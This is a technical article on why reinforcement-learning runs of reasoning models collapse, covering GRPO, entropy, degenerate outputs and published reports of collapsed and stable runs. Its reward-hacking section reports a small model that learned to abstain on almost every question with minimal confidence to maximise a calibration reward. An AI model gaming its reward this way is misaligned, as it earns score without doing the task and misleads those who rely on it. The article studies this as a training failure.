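# Collapse into degenerate outputs in reinforcement learning of reasoning models

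## How reasoning models are trained by reinforcement, and what a collapsed run looks like

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the better attempts more likely. Many runs improve the model, but others collapse, which means that task performance drops sharply partway through training and stays down. The text usually degenerates at the same time into loops, nonsense or near-empty replies.

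Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, report a collapse in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model they were training to answer questions from supplied documents. Within the first 60 steps, its accuracy on the training questions and its score for correct formatting both fell to zero, and the training loss and the gradient spiked. They repeated the run with the same seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), and the second run did not collapse.

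### One step of GRPO

According to Wolfe's *GRPO++*, most open-source reasoning models are trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how well a response will score. GRPO drops that network and compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

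The model being trained is called the policy, a probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of *G* complete responses, or rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question and limited each to 1,024 tokens. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a variant of GRPO that several later teams adopted, sampled 16 but allowed 20,480 tokens, giving each response far more room to go wrong.

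Next, every rollout gets a score. In *DeepSeekMath* the score came from a reward model, another network trained to grade answers. According to Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, DeepSeek trained its later R1 model with rules instead. One rule rewarded a final answer that matched the known solution or code that passed its tests, and another rewarded putting the reasoning between the right tags. A score that a program can compute this way is called a verifiable reward. In the simplest case it is 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

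The advantage measures how much better or worse a rollout did than its group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Code that uses the sample deviation, dividing by seven instead of eight, gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Every token receives its rollout's advantage, so a correct first step in a failed solution gets the same −0.58 as the error that made it fail.

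Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies rare outcomes. If seven of the eight rollouts are correct, the single failure gets an advantage of −2.65. The division also removes the scale of the rewards. Yu and colleagues score answers +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, and the advantages come out the same. But if all eight answers are correct and two of them earn an extra 0.01 for being short, those two get +1.73, the same as if they had solved a problem that the other six had failed.

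When all eight rollouts get the same score, every numerator is zero and the group gives no signal, whether all of them succeeded or all of them failed. These unanimous groups become common as a policy grows consistent. If each rollout has a 25 percent chance of success, about 10 percent of eight-rollout groups are unanimous. At a 99 percent chance, about 92 percent are. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected variance of rewards within a group as *p*(1 − *p*)(*g* − 1)/*g*, for success probability *p* and group size *g*. With eight rollouts, that is 0.16 at *p* = 0.25 and under 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. To address this, Yu and colleagues discard unanimous groups and keep sampling until the batch is full.

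The update then raises or lowers the probability of each token according to the advantage. GRPO limits this change using the importance ratio *ρ*, which is the token's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. At sampling, the two policies are the same and the ratio is 1. The DeepSeekMath team made only one update per batch of rollouts, so the ratio could not drift from 1. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used four updates per batch, so the fourth used rollouts from a policy three updates old.

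Clipping sets a range around 1, typically 0.8 to 1.2, and ignores the part of an update that would push the ratio further out. Suppose a token had probability 0.30 at sampling and has 0.39 now, a ratio of 1.3. In one of the correct rollouts above, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 1.73 = 2.25 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. GRPO takes the smaller. That value no longer depends on the model's weights, so the token gets no further push upward. In a wrong rollout the two terms are −0.75 and −0.69; the smaller is now the unclipped one, and the push downward continues at full strength. (Raschka's pseudocode takes the larger value when the advantage is negative, which reverses the rule. The published objective takes the smaller in both cases.)

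Clipping therefore limits the term on one side only. When the advantage is negative and the ratio is above 1, the term is unbounded, and at a ratio of 10 it is −5.8. The clipping range also restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. Yu and colleagues point out that a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it, whereas a token at 0.9 has a nominal ceiling of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. They suspect that this holds back unlikely but useful choices.

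The last ingredient, the KL penalty, is optional. It penalizes the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the distance at each token as π_ref/π_θ − ln(π_ref/π_θ) − 1, where π_ref and π_θ are the probabilities that the reference and the policy give to that token. The estimate is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. If the policy gives probability 0.5 to a token that the reference puts at one in a million, the distance is about 12.1. With DeepSeekMath's weight of 0.04, the penalty is about 0.48, close in size to the −0.58 for a wrong answer and large enough to discourage nonsense. Yu and colleagues still removed it, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began, and Wolfe finds that people who train reasoning models often do the same.

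Put together, GRPO maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}\Big],\qquad m_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

where *m* is the contribution of token *t* in rollout *i*, *L*ᵢ is the number of tokens in that rollout, *ε* sets the clipping range, *D* is the distance from the reference model at that token and *β* is the weight of the KL penalty. The division by *L*ᵢ means that a token in a 10,000-token ramble counts for a hundredth of a token in a 100-token answer.

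### Next-token entropy

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For probabilities *p*ⱼ it is *H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ, in units called nats. With four candidate tokens:

- probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give *H* ≈ 0.17 nats;
- probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 give *H* ≈ 1.39 nats.

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, entropy can be at most 11.9 nats, which occurs when every token is equally likely. Working models have entropy close to zero, because the earlier words nearly determine most of the later ones. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* reports a mean of 0.227 nats after one pass of supervised fine-tuning (imitation of worked examples, a common stage before reinforcement learning) and 0.120 nats after almost six passes. A healthy value therefore depends on the model and its training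 history, and whether entropy is rising or falling is more informative than any single reading.

### Degenerate outputs and the traces they leave

Trainers can monitor a run by plotting mean reward, entropy, mean response length, the truncation rate (the share of rollouts that hit the length limit) and the gradient norm (the size of the raw update that a batch produces). Different kinds of degenerate output change these curves in different ways.

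| Output | Reward | Entropy | Response length | Truncation rate | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Falls, often late | Rises steeply | May hardly change | May hardly change | Spikes |
| Repetition | Falls | Low inside a loop, though the average may be high | Rises if the loop never ends | Rises with length | No fixed pattern |
| Runaway length | Falls as answers get cut off | Often rises | Climbs, then flattens at the limit | Climbs | No fixed pattern |
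| Shrinking length | Accuracy falls; total reward may hold up if brevity earns points | No fixed pattern | Drops suddenly | Near zero | Fades once scores in a group agree |
| One answer for every prompt | Settles at whatever that answer earns | Near zero | Nearly constant | Usually near zero | Fades |

Collapse into gibberish produces the most dramatic training curves, and others change before the reward falls. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions using a search engine. Between steps 60 and 120 of one run, the reward was still rising while the probability the model assigned to correct responses was already falling. The gradient then surged and the reward dropped. Entropy rose sharply before the collapse, but response length hardly changed. Some rollouts began with a plausible sentence and then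 drifted into nonsense.

Repetitive loops are harder to identify from entropy. Once a phrase has repeated a few times, the next token is almost certain, so entropy inside the loop should be low. Yet Yu and colleagues list repetition, along with gibberish, as occurring with excessively high entropy. Both may be right, since an average over all tokens includes the wandering text that leads into a loop as well as the loop itself. Reading the outputs is therefore a safer way to detect loops than relying on the entropy curve.

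When responses keep getting longer, their mean length eventually levels off at the length limit, so the truncation rate is a better guide. A truncated rollout usually has no final answer, so the verifier marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound. Rising length alone is weak evidence of collapse, because responses also get longer in healthy reasoning runs. Yu and colleagues use both length and accuracy on held-out problems to judge whether a run is deteriorating.

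*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes a sudden and severe drop in both length and accuracy after trainers add a penalty for long answers. If every rollout in a group is equally short and equally wrong, they all get the same score, so their advantages are zero and the policy gets no signal that could help it recover. A policy that gives the same answer to every prompt gets stuck for the same reason. In such runs the gradient norm shrinks, whereas it would spike in a run that collapses into gibberish, and the training curves can look stable.

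### Entropy collapse and entropy explosion

"Collapse" is also the usual word for two opposite changes in entropy. In entropy collapse, the next-token distribution becomes so peaked that the samples for a prompt are nearly identical. In entropy explosion, the distribution flattens until the policy emits near-random tokens.

Entropy can collapse during a run without the score falling. Yu and colleagues saw entropy drop quickly in their first GRPO runs, with nearly identical responses in some groups. Their plain GRPO baseline still reached 30 percent on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Its score levelled off early rather than collapsing, and their full recipe later reached 50 percent. *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes training under falling entropy as relatively stable but with too little exploration,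 and treats sudden degradation as a separate problem that arises when updates become brittle.

Entropy explosion is the more destructive of the two. YSS and colleagues followed two models across two datasets each, and in all four settings reward fell as entropy rose sharply. They had picked configurations that collapse, so the result shows what accompanies a collapse but not how often one happens. Their definition is unusually explicit. Reward must fall below half its value within 50 gradient steps and stay there for at least 10 consecutive steps. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines collapse as an abrupt, severe drop in mean reward on training rollouts, and uses validation accuracy as supporting evidence. Neither definition covers a run whose outputs lose variety without a drop in reward.

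Entropy collapse and entropy explosion can also follow one another. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, lists entropy that "collapses, then explodes" as a single symptom. The first version of Verma's search agent had entropy collapse, and the second and third had entropy explosion instead.

### Reward hacking

The score that a program computes in training is a proxy reward, which stands in for the quality the designers want. Reward hacking is learning behaviour that raises this score without doing the intended task. The optimiser works properly in such cases, but the target is wrong. Tan and colleagues give an example that uses the same model and questions as their collapsed run. They asked the model to state a confidence *c* with each answer, and in one experiment they rewarded only the match between confidence and outcome: ln *c* for a right answer and ln(1 − *c*)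 for a wrong one. A policy that tries to answer every question, is right 60 percent of the time and states a confidence of 0.6 receives −0.67 on average. A policy that declines every question, which counts as a wrong answer, and states the lowest available confidence, about half a percent, receives −0.005. Gemma 4 E2B ended up with the second policy, abstaining on almost every question with an accuracy of zero. Rule-based correctness checks reduce the opportunities for reward hacking but do not eliminate them. Wolfe notes that a policy can still collect reward on multiple-choice questions by guessing.

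Gemma 4 E2B thus reached zero accuracy twice, once in a breakdown that did not recur on a second attempt and once by earning nearly the maximum possible reward. The two failures need entirely different remedies, because a more stable optimiser would only have reached the second result more reliably. Diagnosing any collapsed run therefore requires determining whether training broke down or the policy learned what it was rewarded for.

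## Reports from open training runs: what was seen and how often

Much of the early evidence about collapse comes from teams that were trying to train a good model and described what went wrong. These reports are observational. Teams that report different stability usually also differ in model, task, batch size and stopping point, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The reports can still show that a given failure happens, and roughly when.

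### Runs that collapsed

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to write search queries while reasoning, read the retrieved passages and then answer. They ran both GRPO and PPO on four models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, with 3 or 7 billion parameters and with or without instruction tuning. Training lasted 500 steps, and the only reward was for exactly matching the reference answer. GRPO learned faster, because PPO's second network, the critic, needs a warm-up before its score predictions are useful. But GRPO's reward collapsed "after training for many steps", while PPO's stayed stable. They don't report the step at which the collapse occurred. In one caption they write more cautiously that GRPO "may exhibit instability", so it is unclear how many of the four GRPO runs failed.

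The final scores do not reflect the failures, because Jin and colleagues saved the model every 100 steps and, when a run diverged, used the most recent stable copy. Averaged over seven sets of questions, GRPO's scores were higher than PPO's on three of the four models (39.6 versus 38.5 percent on the instruction-tuned 7B model, for example) and clearly lower on the fourth, the 7B base model (35.0 versus 43.1 percent). From these averages alone, GRPO would seem slightly better in most cases.

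The same practice makes their test of group size harder to interpret. They sampled one, three or five rollouts per question on the 7B base model. With one rollout there is no group to compare against, and GRPO reduces to REINFORCE, a much older algorithm. Runs with larger groups generally learned faster but seemed more prone to collapse, and the average score fell from 41.0 percent with one rollout to 36.3 with three and 35.0 with five. Part of that decline may be because they scored collapsed runs at an earlier, less trained checkpoint.

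PPO also became unstable when the search engine returned five passages instead of three. Its reward climbed fastest for the first 200 steps, then gradually declined and became erratic. Jin and colleagues suspect that the extra passages were often irrelevant and that the model learned from them to ignore what it retrieved.

A second team had the same problem. *S³-R1* (2026) describes the Search-R1 baseline as "prone to performance collapses and high variance". It reports that its own curve rose steadily for much longer, and attributes this to a limit on negative advantages and a denser reward. This second report is useful, although the team was presenting a competing method. Deng and colleagues, whose search agent collapsed in a similar way, later proposed a mechanism.

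PPO does not always do better than GRPO. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models as agents that act over several turns. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three toy tasks: Bandit (choosing between options with uncertain payoffs), Sokoban (pushing boxes into place, where a bad push can be impossible to undo) and Frozen Lake (crossing a grid where moves can randomly go in the wrong direction). They trained a 3-billion-parameter version on WebShop, a simulated online store. Each run lasted 100 to 200 iterations, with 16 rollouts from each of 8 starting prompts.

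On Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved at first and then collapsed under both PPO and GRPO, though later under PPO. On Frozen Lake, GRPO was steadier, while PPO performed near-optimally around iteration 40 but its reward collapsed at iteration 90. Wang and colleagues suspect that the game's random moves make it hard for PPO's critic to judge how good a position is. Neither algorithm collapsed on WebShop, where the model already did well at the start. In total, five of the eight combinations of task and algorithm collapsed.

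The model mostly repeated itself from one answer to the next, not within a single answer. Early in training on the Bandit task, it reasoned in varied ways about what the options' names might imply, but later it used fixed phrasing. Wang and colleagues call this the "Echo Trap". Training rewards a template that happened to work, the template replaces the alternatives, and the model then learns from its own increasingly uniform output. They also associate rapid or erratic rises in entropy with the GRPO failures on Bandit and Sokoban. Less varied output would not by itself produce those rises, so the label probably covers more than one kind of failure.

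They also looked for early warnings of collapse. In the Frozen Lake run with PPO, the spread of rewards within groups dropped at iteration 40, and the reward dropped at iteration 90. On Bandit, the spread reached its lowest point around iteration 70, the reward peaked around 120, and the gradient spiked at 170. On Sokoban, the spread and the mean reward fell together near iteration 10, so there was no warning. An early drop in spread is also ambiguous, because a policy that has mastered its task gets the same score on every rollout too.

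Wang and colleagues then trained only on the prompts whose rewards varied most. PPO on Frozen Lake stayed stable for 140 steps instead of 100 when they kept 75 percent of the rollouts, and it did not collapse within the run when they kept half. This helped GRPO only modestly.

*Iteration 30. Solve RL Collapse* (2025), a practitioner's log, reports a failure that took thousands of steps to appear. The practitioner was training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to write programs that solve the coloured-grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. GRPO updated a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) instead of the whole network. After about 5,000 steps, or more than 12 passes through the puzzles, outputs began to repeat the same text until they reached the 1,024-token limit. The average solution needed only about 400 tokens, so the limit itself was not the problem.

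The practitioner then added a repetition penalty, which makes the sampling software less likely to reuse tokens that have already appeared. After that, the model produced gibberish. It seemed to go wrong at some token and continue incoherently from there. The penalty may have replaced one symptom with another. It also means that the rollouts no longer come from quite the distribution that the trainer is updating, which may have contributed. The log contains no clean test of either idea, because many of the later runs used a doubled learning rate to provoke a collapse, and all 16 of the cluster runs listed kept some repetition penalty.

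Neither simplifying the reward nor dropping 4-bit quantization (storing the weights at reduced precision) helped against the collapse, although training ran twice as fast without quantization. Raising the weight of the KL penalty in stages from 0.002 to 0.04 seemed to delay the truncated outputs but did not prevent them. Some combinations of repetition penalty and truncation handling did prevent the collapse, but the reward then stopped improving. The entry ends with a list of things still to try.

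The KL penalty appeared far more effective in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which trained models on questions about spatial layout. Removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and a weight of just 0.0001, 400 times smaller than in *DeepSeekMath*, was enough to prevent it. At that weight, even a token that the policy favours and the reference puts at one in a million would incur a penalty of only about 0.001, while advantages are typically around 1. The penalty could still matter in unanimous groups, where nothing else updates the policy. The run with the penalty may also have avoided collapse by chance.

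### Long runs that stayed stable

In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained two 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics models for 4,380 and 3,440 steps, and neither collapsed. Each run used 32 GPUs for about 15 days. The recipe was close to plain GRPO, with no KL penalty and no entropy bonus. Its one stabilising measure was to raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. In the 4,380-step run, entropy moved between 1.0 and 1.6 late in training with no lasting trend. Mean response length fell from roughly 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 by step 1,000 and stayed there. Two variants of the recipe, which added a length penalty and a more lenient answer checker, ran for over 3,000 steps and levelled off at lower scores, but neither collapsed.

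These runs share some settings with runs that failed. He and colleagues split each batch of 256 questions into mini-batches of 64, which makes four updates per batch. YSS and colleagues also made four updates per batch, and their runs collapsed in all four of their settings. Reusing rollouts for several updates is therefore not enough on its own to cause collapse. However, both of He and colleagues' starting models had already learned to reason by imitating larger models, and both were trained only on mathematics. He and colleagues say they cannot isolate which factor kept the runs stable.

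Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, started from models with no such preparation. They used PPO without a KL penalty on Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They made exactly one policy update per batch, as the DeepSeekMath team had done, and reported steady improvement at every size. The 32B model trained for 1,100 steps on the full data and another 100 on its hardest problems. Its response length fluctuated noticeably while the reward kept rising, so an erratic length curve does not necessarily mean that a run is failing.

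Their recipe was still sensitive to λ, a setting in PPO's advantage estimate that controls how much the algorithm relies on the critic's intermediate predictions instead of the final outcome. Training was stable at λ = 1, where the estimate uses the outcome in full. At 0.95, the reward rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length became unstable. A critic can evidently destabilise a run as well as steady it, which fits the Frozen Lake result.

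*VAPO* (2025), another PPO variant for long mathematical reasoning, reports no crashes and similar results across "multiple runs". *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) used DAPO to train Qwen3.5-9B with three seeds, and the final scores were within about 0.6 points of one another.

ProRL is harder to classify because its teams intervened during training. According to He and colleagues, the first version trained one of the same 1.5B models for 2,450 steps, and a second version added 1,000 more. The teams reset the reference model when the policy had moved too far from it, and they scheduled length penalties after response length drifted. The run is good evidence that trainers can keep a long run going with such repairs, but it doesn't show what would have happened without them.

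Step counts from different reports are a poor guide to how long a run lasted, because a step can cover anything from one puzzle to thousands of rollouts. He and colleagues generated 2,048 rollouts per step, about 9 million over the longer run, while the ARC model trained on roughly one puzzle per step. If the early ARC runs used 16 attempts per puzzle, as most later ones did, the 5,000 steps before the collapse came to about 80,000 rollouts, as many as He and colleagues generated in 40 steps. Measured that way, the ARC run collapsed almost immediately. Measured in weight updates, it collapsed well into training, at the equivalent of step 1,250 in He and colleagues' run.

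The use of a KL penalty does not distinguish the stable runs from the collapsed ones either. Hu and colleagues found that their 7B model trained best and most stably without a KL term, the opposite of the visual-spatial result. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's R1, lists several projects that performed strongly without the penalty, including DAPO and Xiaomi's MiMo, and two that improved substantially with it, Light-R1 and Logic-RL. In a test by the Skywork-OR1 team, the penalty kept the policy so close to the reference model that its score on competition problems stopped rising.

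The evidence for the largest open models is mostly indirect. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) covers the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. The earliest report, on DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025, and the latest, on Ling and Ring 2.6, dates from June 2026. Pan recorded which of 13 widely adopted training methods each report mentions, and six reports mention at least one. The MiniMax-M1 team tried the higher clipping limit but dropped it and introduced its own method, CISPO, which also addresses entropy collapse. The Ring-1T team did much the same with corrections for training-inference mismatch, in which the sampling and training software assign different probabilities to the same token. A team that adopts a stabiliser has presumably met instability or expects to, but Pan's list of methods can't show which.

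Sorted by outcome, the reports look like this:

| Outcome | Report | Model and task | Algorithm | Runs or settings | When, or how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, search questions | GRPO | Up to 4 | After "many" of 500 steps |
| Collapsed | Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B, Bandit and Sokoban | GRPO and PPO | 4 | Within 200 iterations |
| Collapsed | Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B, Frozen Lake | PPO | 1 | Iteration 90 |
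| Collapsed | *Iteration 30. Solve RL Collapse* | Llama 3.1 8B, ARC puzzles | GRPO | 16 listed, with mixed results | First seen after about 5,000 steps |
| Collapsed | *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* | Visual-spatial questions | R1-Zero style, no KL penalty | — | — |
| Stable | Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, search questions | PPO | 4 | 500 steps |
| Stable | Wang and colleagues | Frozen Lake (0.5B) and WebShop (3B) | GRPO on both, PPO on WebShop | 3 | Up to 200 iterations |
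| Stable | He and colleagues | Two 1.5B models, mathematics | GRPO | 4, including variants | Over 3,000 to 4,380 steps |
| Stable | Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B to 32B, mathematics and reasoning | PPO | 4 sizes | 1,200 steps at 32B |
| Stable | *VAPO* | Long mathematical reasoning | PPO variant | "Multiple" | — |
| Stable | *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* | Qwen3.5-9B, visual reasoning | DAPO | 3 seeds | — |
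| Not stated | ProRL, as described by He and colleagues | 1.5B model, mathematics | RL with reference resets | 2 successive versions | 3,450 steps in total |
| Not stated | 13 large open models, as surveyed by Pan | At least 100B parameters | Various | 13 | — |

### How often runs collapse

The closest thing to a count comes from Pan, who screened 7,075 issues and discussions that users had opened since January 2025 in seven open-source training frameworks. A keyword search narrowed these to 648, and one reader checked the title and opening post of each. In 48 threads, the opening post described a training failure in an actual run. Of these, 23 described a collapse or divergence, such as a reward that dropped to zero, without naming a cause. Another 12 named training-inference mismatch, and five named drifting response length.

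The 48 reports make up 0.7 percent of the threads, but this is not a collapse rate for runs. Someone whose run collapses may restart it, ask a colleague or give up without posting about it, so Pan treats the counts as lower bounds. A random sample of 250 threads that the keyword search did not match contained no failure reports. This suggests that the search missed few, but zero in 250 is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true share as high as about 1.2 percent. At that share, the search would have missed about 77 failure reports, more than the 48 it found.

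Nobody in the threads named entropy collapse, although 87 of the 1,598 papers that proposed a general training method address it in their abstracts. A run whose outputs lose variety keeps going and may keep scoring well, so its owner may never notice the loss or think to report it. Some of the 23 unexplained collapses may have begun with entropy collapse.

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of comparable runs that people launched, which no source reports. Most failed runs go unpublished. Verma describes the published record as "by construction, the small fraction of runs that worked". Hu and colleagues mention "frustrating failures" before reaching their stable recipe, but a count of stable final runs would not include those failures.

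Reruns can also hide failures if a paper reports only the reruns. In an appendix on "experimental anomalies", Tan and colleagues warn of possible collapses and describe runs in which a 3B Qwen model's stated confidence stuck near 0.1 for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. They reran these experiments from the same starting model and plotted the original runs beside the reruns.

Papers that propose a fix bias the record in the opposite direction, toward more failures, because they need a baseline that fails. Pan sampled 150 method papers from 2025 that none of the seven frameworks had adopted and found that 70 percent cited a named training failure as their motivation, compared with 84 percent of 31 adopted papers. These failures include milder problems than collapse, such as sparse rewards. He et al. add that many such papers test their fixes on baselines that are already complicated,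 so the instability may come from earlier additions. This objection is valid even though it supports their own position that simple recipes suffice.

A made-up example shows how much the two kinds of selection can distort the reported collapse rate. Suppose that 30 percent of runs collapse, independently of one another. If every team restarts until a run succeeds and publishes only that run, the published collapse rate is zero, and about 43 collapsed runs go unreported for every 100 published successes. If a team instead tries five baseline configurations and presents one that collapses, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent.

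Even with a complete list of runs, the number counted as collapsed would depend on the definition of collapse. YSS and colleagues count a run if its reward falls by more than half within 50 steps and stays down. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* requires a drop of at least 5 percent from peak accuracy for 200 consecutive steps, together with reasoning shorter than a set threshold (500 tokens for the mathematics test MATH-500, for example). A run that slides from 80 to 70 percent accuracy with very short answers can meet the second definition but not the first. Because of its length requirement, the second definition also excludes runs that break into long stretches of gibberish, however low their accuracy falls, though the first can include them.

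Looser use of the word "collapse" widens the gap further. Verma writes that the plain GRPO baseline in *DAPO* "collapsed", but its score levelled off instead of dropping. Anyone who defines collapse as a drop in task performance would say the run finished normally.

These reports do not establish how often reasoning runs collapse in general. Wang and colleagues saw five collapses in eight settings, and He and colleagues saw none in four. Pooling the results gives five in twelve, but that figure mainly reflects which tasks and models the two teams chose. A collapse rate has a clear meaning for a single fixed recipe, because a team can run the same configuration many times and count the failures.

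## Repeated runs and controlled sweeps: why one run collapses and a similar one does not

Measuring how often a fixed recipe fails takes a lot of compute, because each repeat uses as much as the original run. Teams that do repeat a run usually stop at two or three. Several studies from 2026 repeated a configuration or changed one setting at a time, which helps distinguish collapses caused by chance from those caused by the settings.

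### Four seeds, two outcomes

Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026), in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on Countdown. In this puzzle the player combines two to five given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once. They trained a LoRA adapter for 1,600 updates with four rollouts per prompt, and repeated the run with four seeds. They also tried two curricula, which begin with easy puzzles and move towards hard ones. One curriculum followed a fixed schedule, and the other adjusted its pace to the model's accuracy. The final accuracies, in percent, were:

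| Method | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Seed 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 43.2 | 47.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 26.4 |
| Fixed curriculum | 44.5 | 41.9 | 19.2 | 34.3 | 35.0 |
| Adaptive curriculum | 45.8 | 58.9 | 25.1 | 39.9 | 42.4 |

Every plain GRPO run finished more than 16 points from the mean of 26.4 percent, so the mean is a poor summary of the individual runs. A team that ran only one seed would have reported a success with seed 43 or a failure with seed 44.

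Pant and colleagues give no sample outputs from the two failed runs and no training curves for plain GRPO, so it is unclear whether the runs improved and then broke down or never began to learn. The two runs had separate checkpoints but identical accuracy at each of the four difficulty levels, which would be unlikely if the models were producing unrelated gibberish. Both models may instead have learned the same fixed procedure, such as always adding the numbers in the order given, which would solve the same few puzzles both times. Reading a few dozen outputs would probably settle the question.

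No run with either curriculum collapsed, but this is weak evidence that curricula prevent collapse. If two failures had occurred at random among the twelve runs, both would have been in the plain GRPO group about 9 percent of the time. The adaptive curriculum was also sensitive to its settings. When Pant and colleagues kept its spread of difficulties fixed on seed 43, accuracy fell from 58.9 to 26.2 percent.

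Seeds 44 and 1 finished lowest under all three methods. If the seeds had no lasting effect, the two that failed under plain GRPO would also be the bottom two under both curricula only one time in 36. Something the seed sets before training, such as the adapter's random starting weights, may have made learning harder in those runs. The evidence is weak, because there were only four seeds and the pattern was noticed after the fact.

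### How little a few runs can establish

Suppose that each run of a recipe collapses independently with the same probability *p*. An exact 95 percent interval leaves out the values of *p* that would make the observed count too surprising. For two collapses in four runs, the lower end is the value at which two or more collapses would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

$$1-(1-p)^4-4p(1-p)^3=0.025$$

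The solution is *p* ≈ 0.068, and by symmetry the upper end is about 0.932. The Countdown result is therefore compatible with any collapse rate from about 7 to 93 percent.

A few clean runs are hardly more informative. After three runs without a collapse, the interval for the probability of collapse still extends from zero to 71 percent. Its upper end falls below 10 percent only after 36 clean runs.

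The same arithmetic applies to proposed fixes. If a recipe collapses 30 percent of the time and someone adds a change that does nothing, there is still about a 34 percent chance (0.7³) that the next three runs all stay stable. Comparing one collapsed baseline run with one stable run that includes the fix gives even weaker evidence that the fix works.

### What repeating a seed does not repeat

*WinDOM* (2026) trained small models to locate elements on a computer screen. Its three repeats started from the same weights, but the seed changed which 8,000 training prompts were used, their order and the random draws during sampling. Fixing all of these still does not guarantee the same run. Tan and colleagues found that a collapse disappeared on a rerun with the same seeds.

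Similar runs can also end differently outside language models. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports experiments on agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings and use it to choose actions. With identical code, five of eight seeds collapsed on one task, and none of the same eight collapsed on another. One seed collapsed on an RTX 3080 graphics card but not on an RTX 5090. The paper does not isolate the cause. In language-model training, rounding is one plausible explanation for a difference between hardware. Different hardware can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits of a probability. Occasionally this changes which token is sampled, and then the rest of the rollout, its score and all later updates differ.

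*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) also reports two language-model runs with identical settings but different outcomes. Both trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an objective that gave more weight to penalising wrong answers than to rewarding right ones. One run stayed fairly stable, and the other collapsed after about step 78. The paper warns that this emphasis can cause collapse if it is too strong or lasts too long, so the setting was already risky. In a length-reward experiment, too, only one of the two seeds collapsed.

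### Repeated runs that agree

Most of the repeated GRPO runs published in 2026 ended with similar results, and none of the runs described here collapsed. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) each repeated a plain GRPO baseline three times on mathematics. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) ran two seeds of a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

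| Source | Model and task | Runs | Final scores (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5B, mathematics | 3 | 48.4, standard deviation 0.46 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 7B, mathematics | 3 | 58.9, standard deviation 0.44 |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | Mathematics | 3 | 50.22, 50.16, 49.50 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competition mathematics | 3 | 8.4, 7.6, 8.7 |
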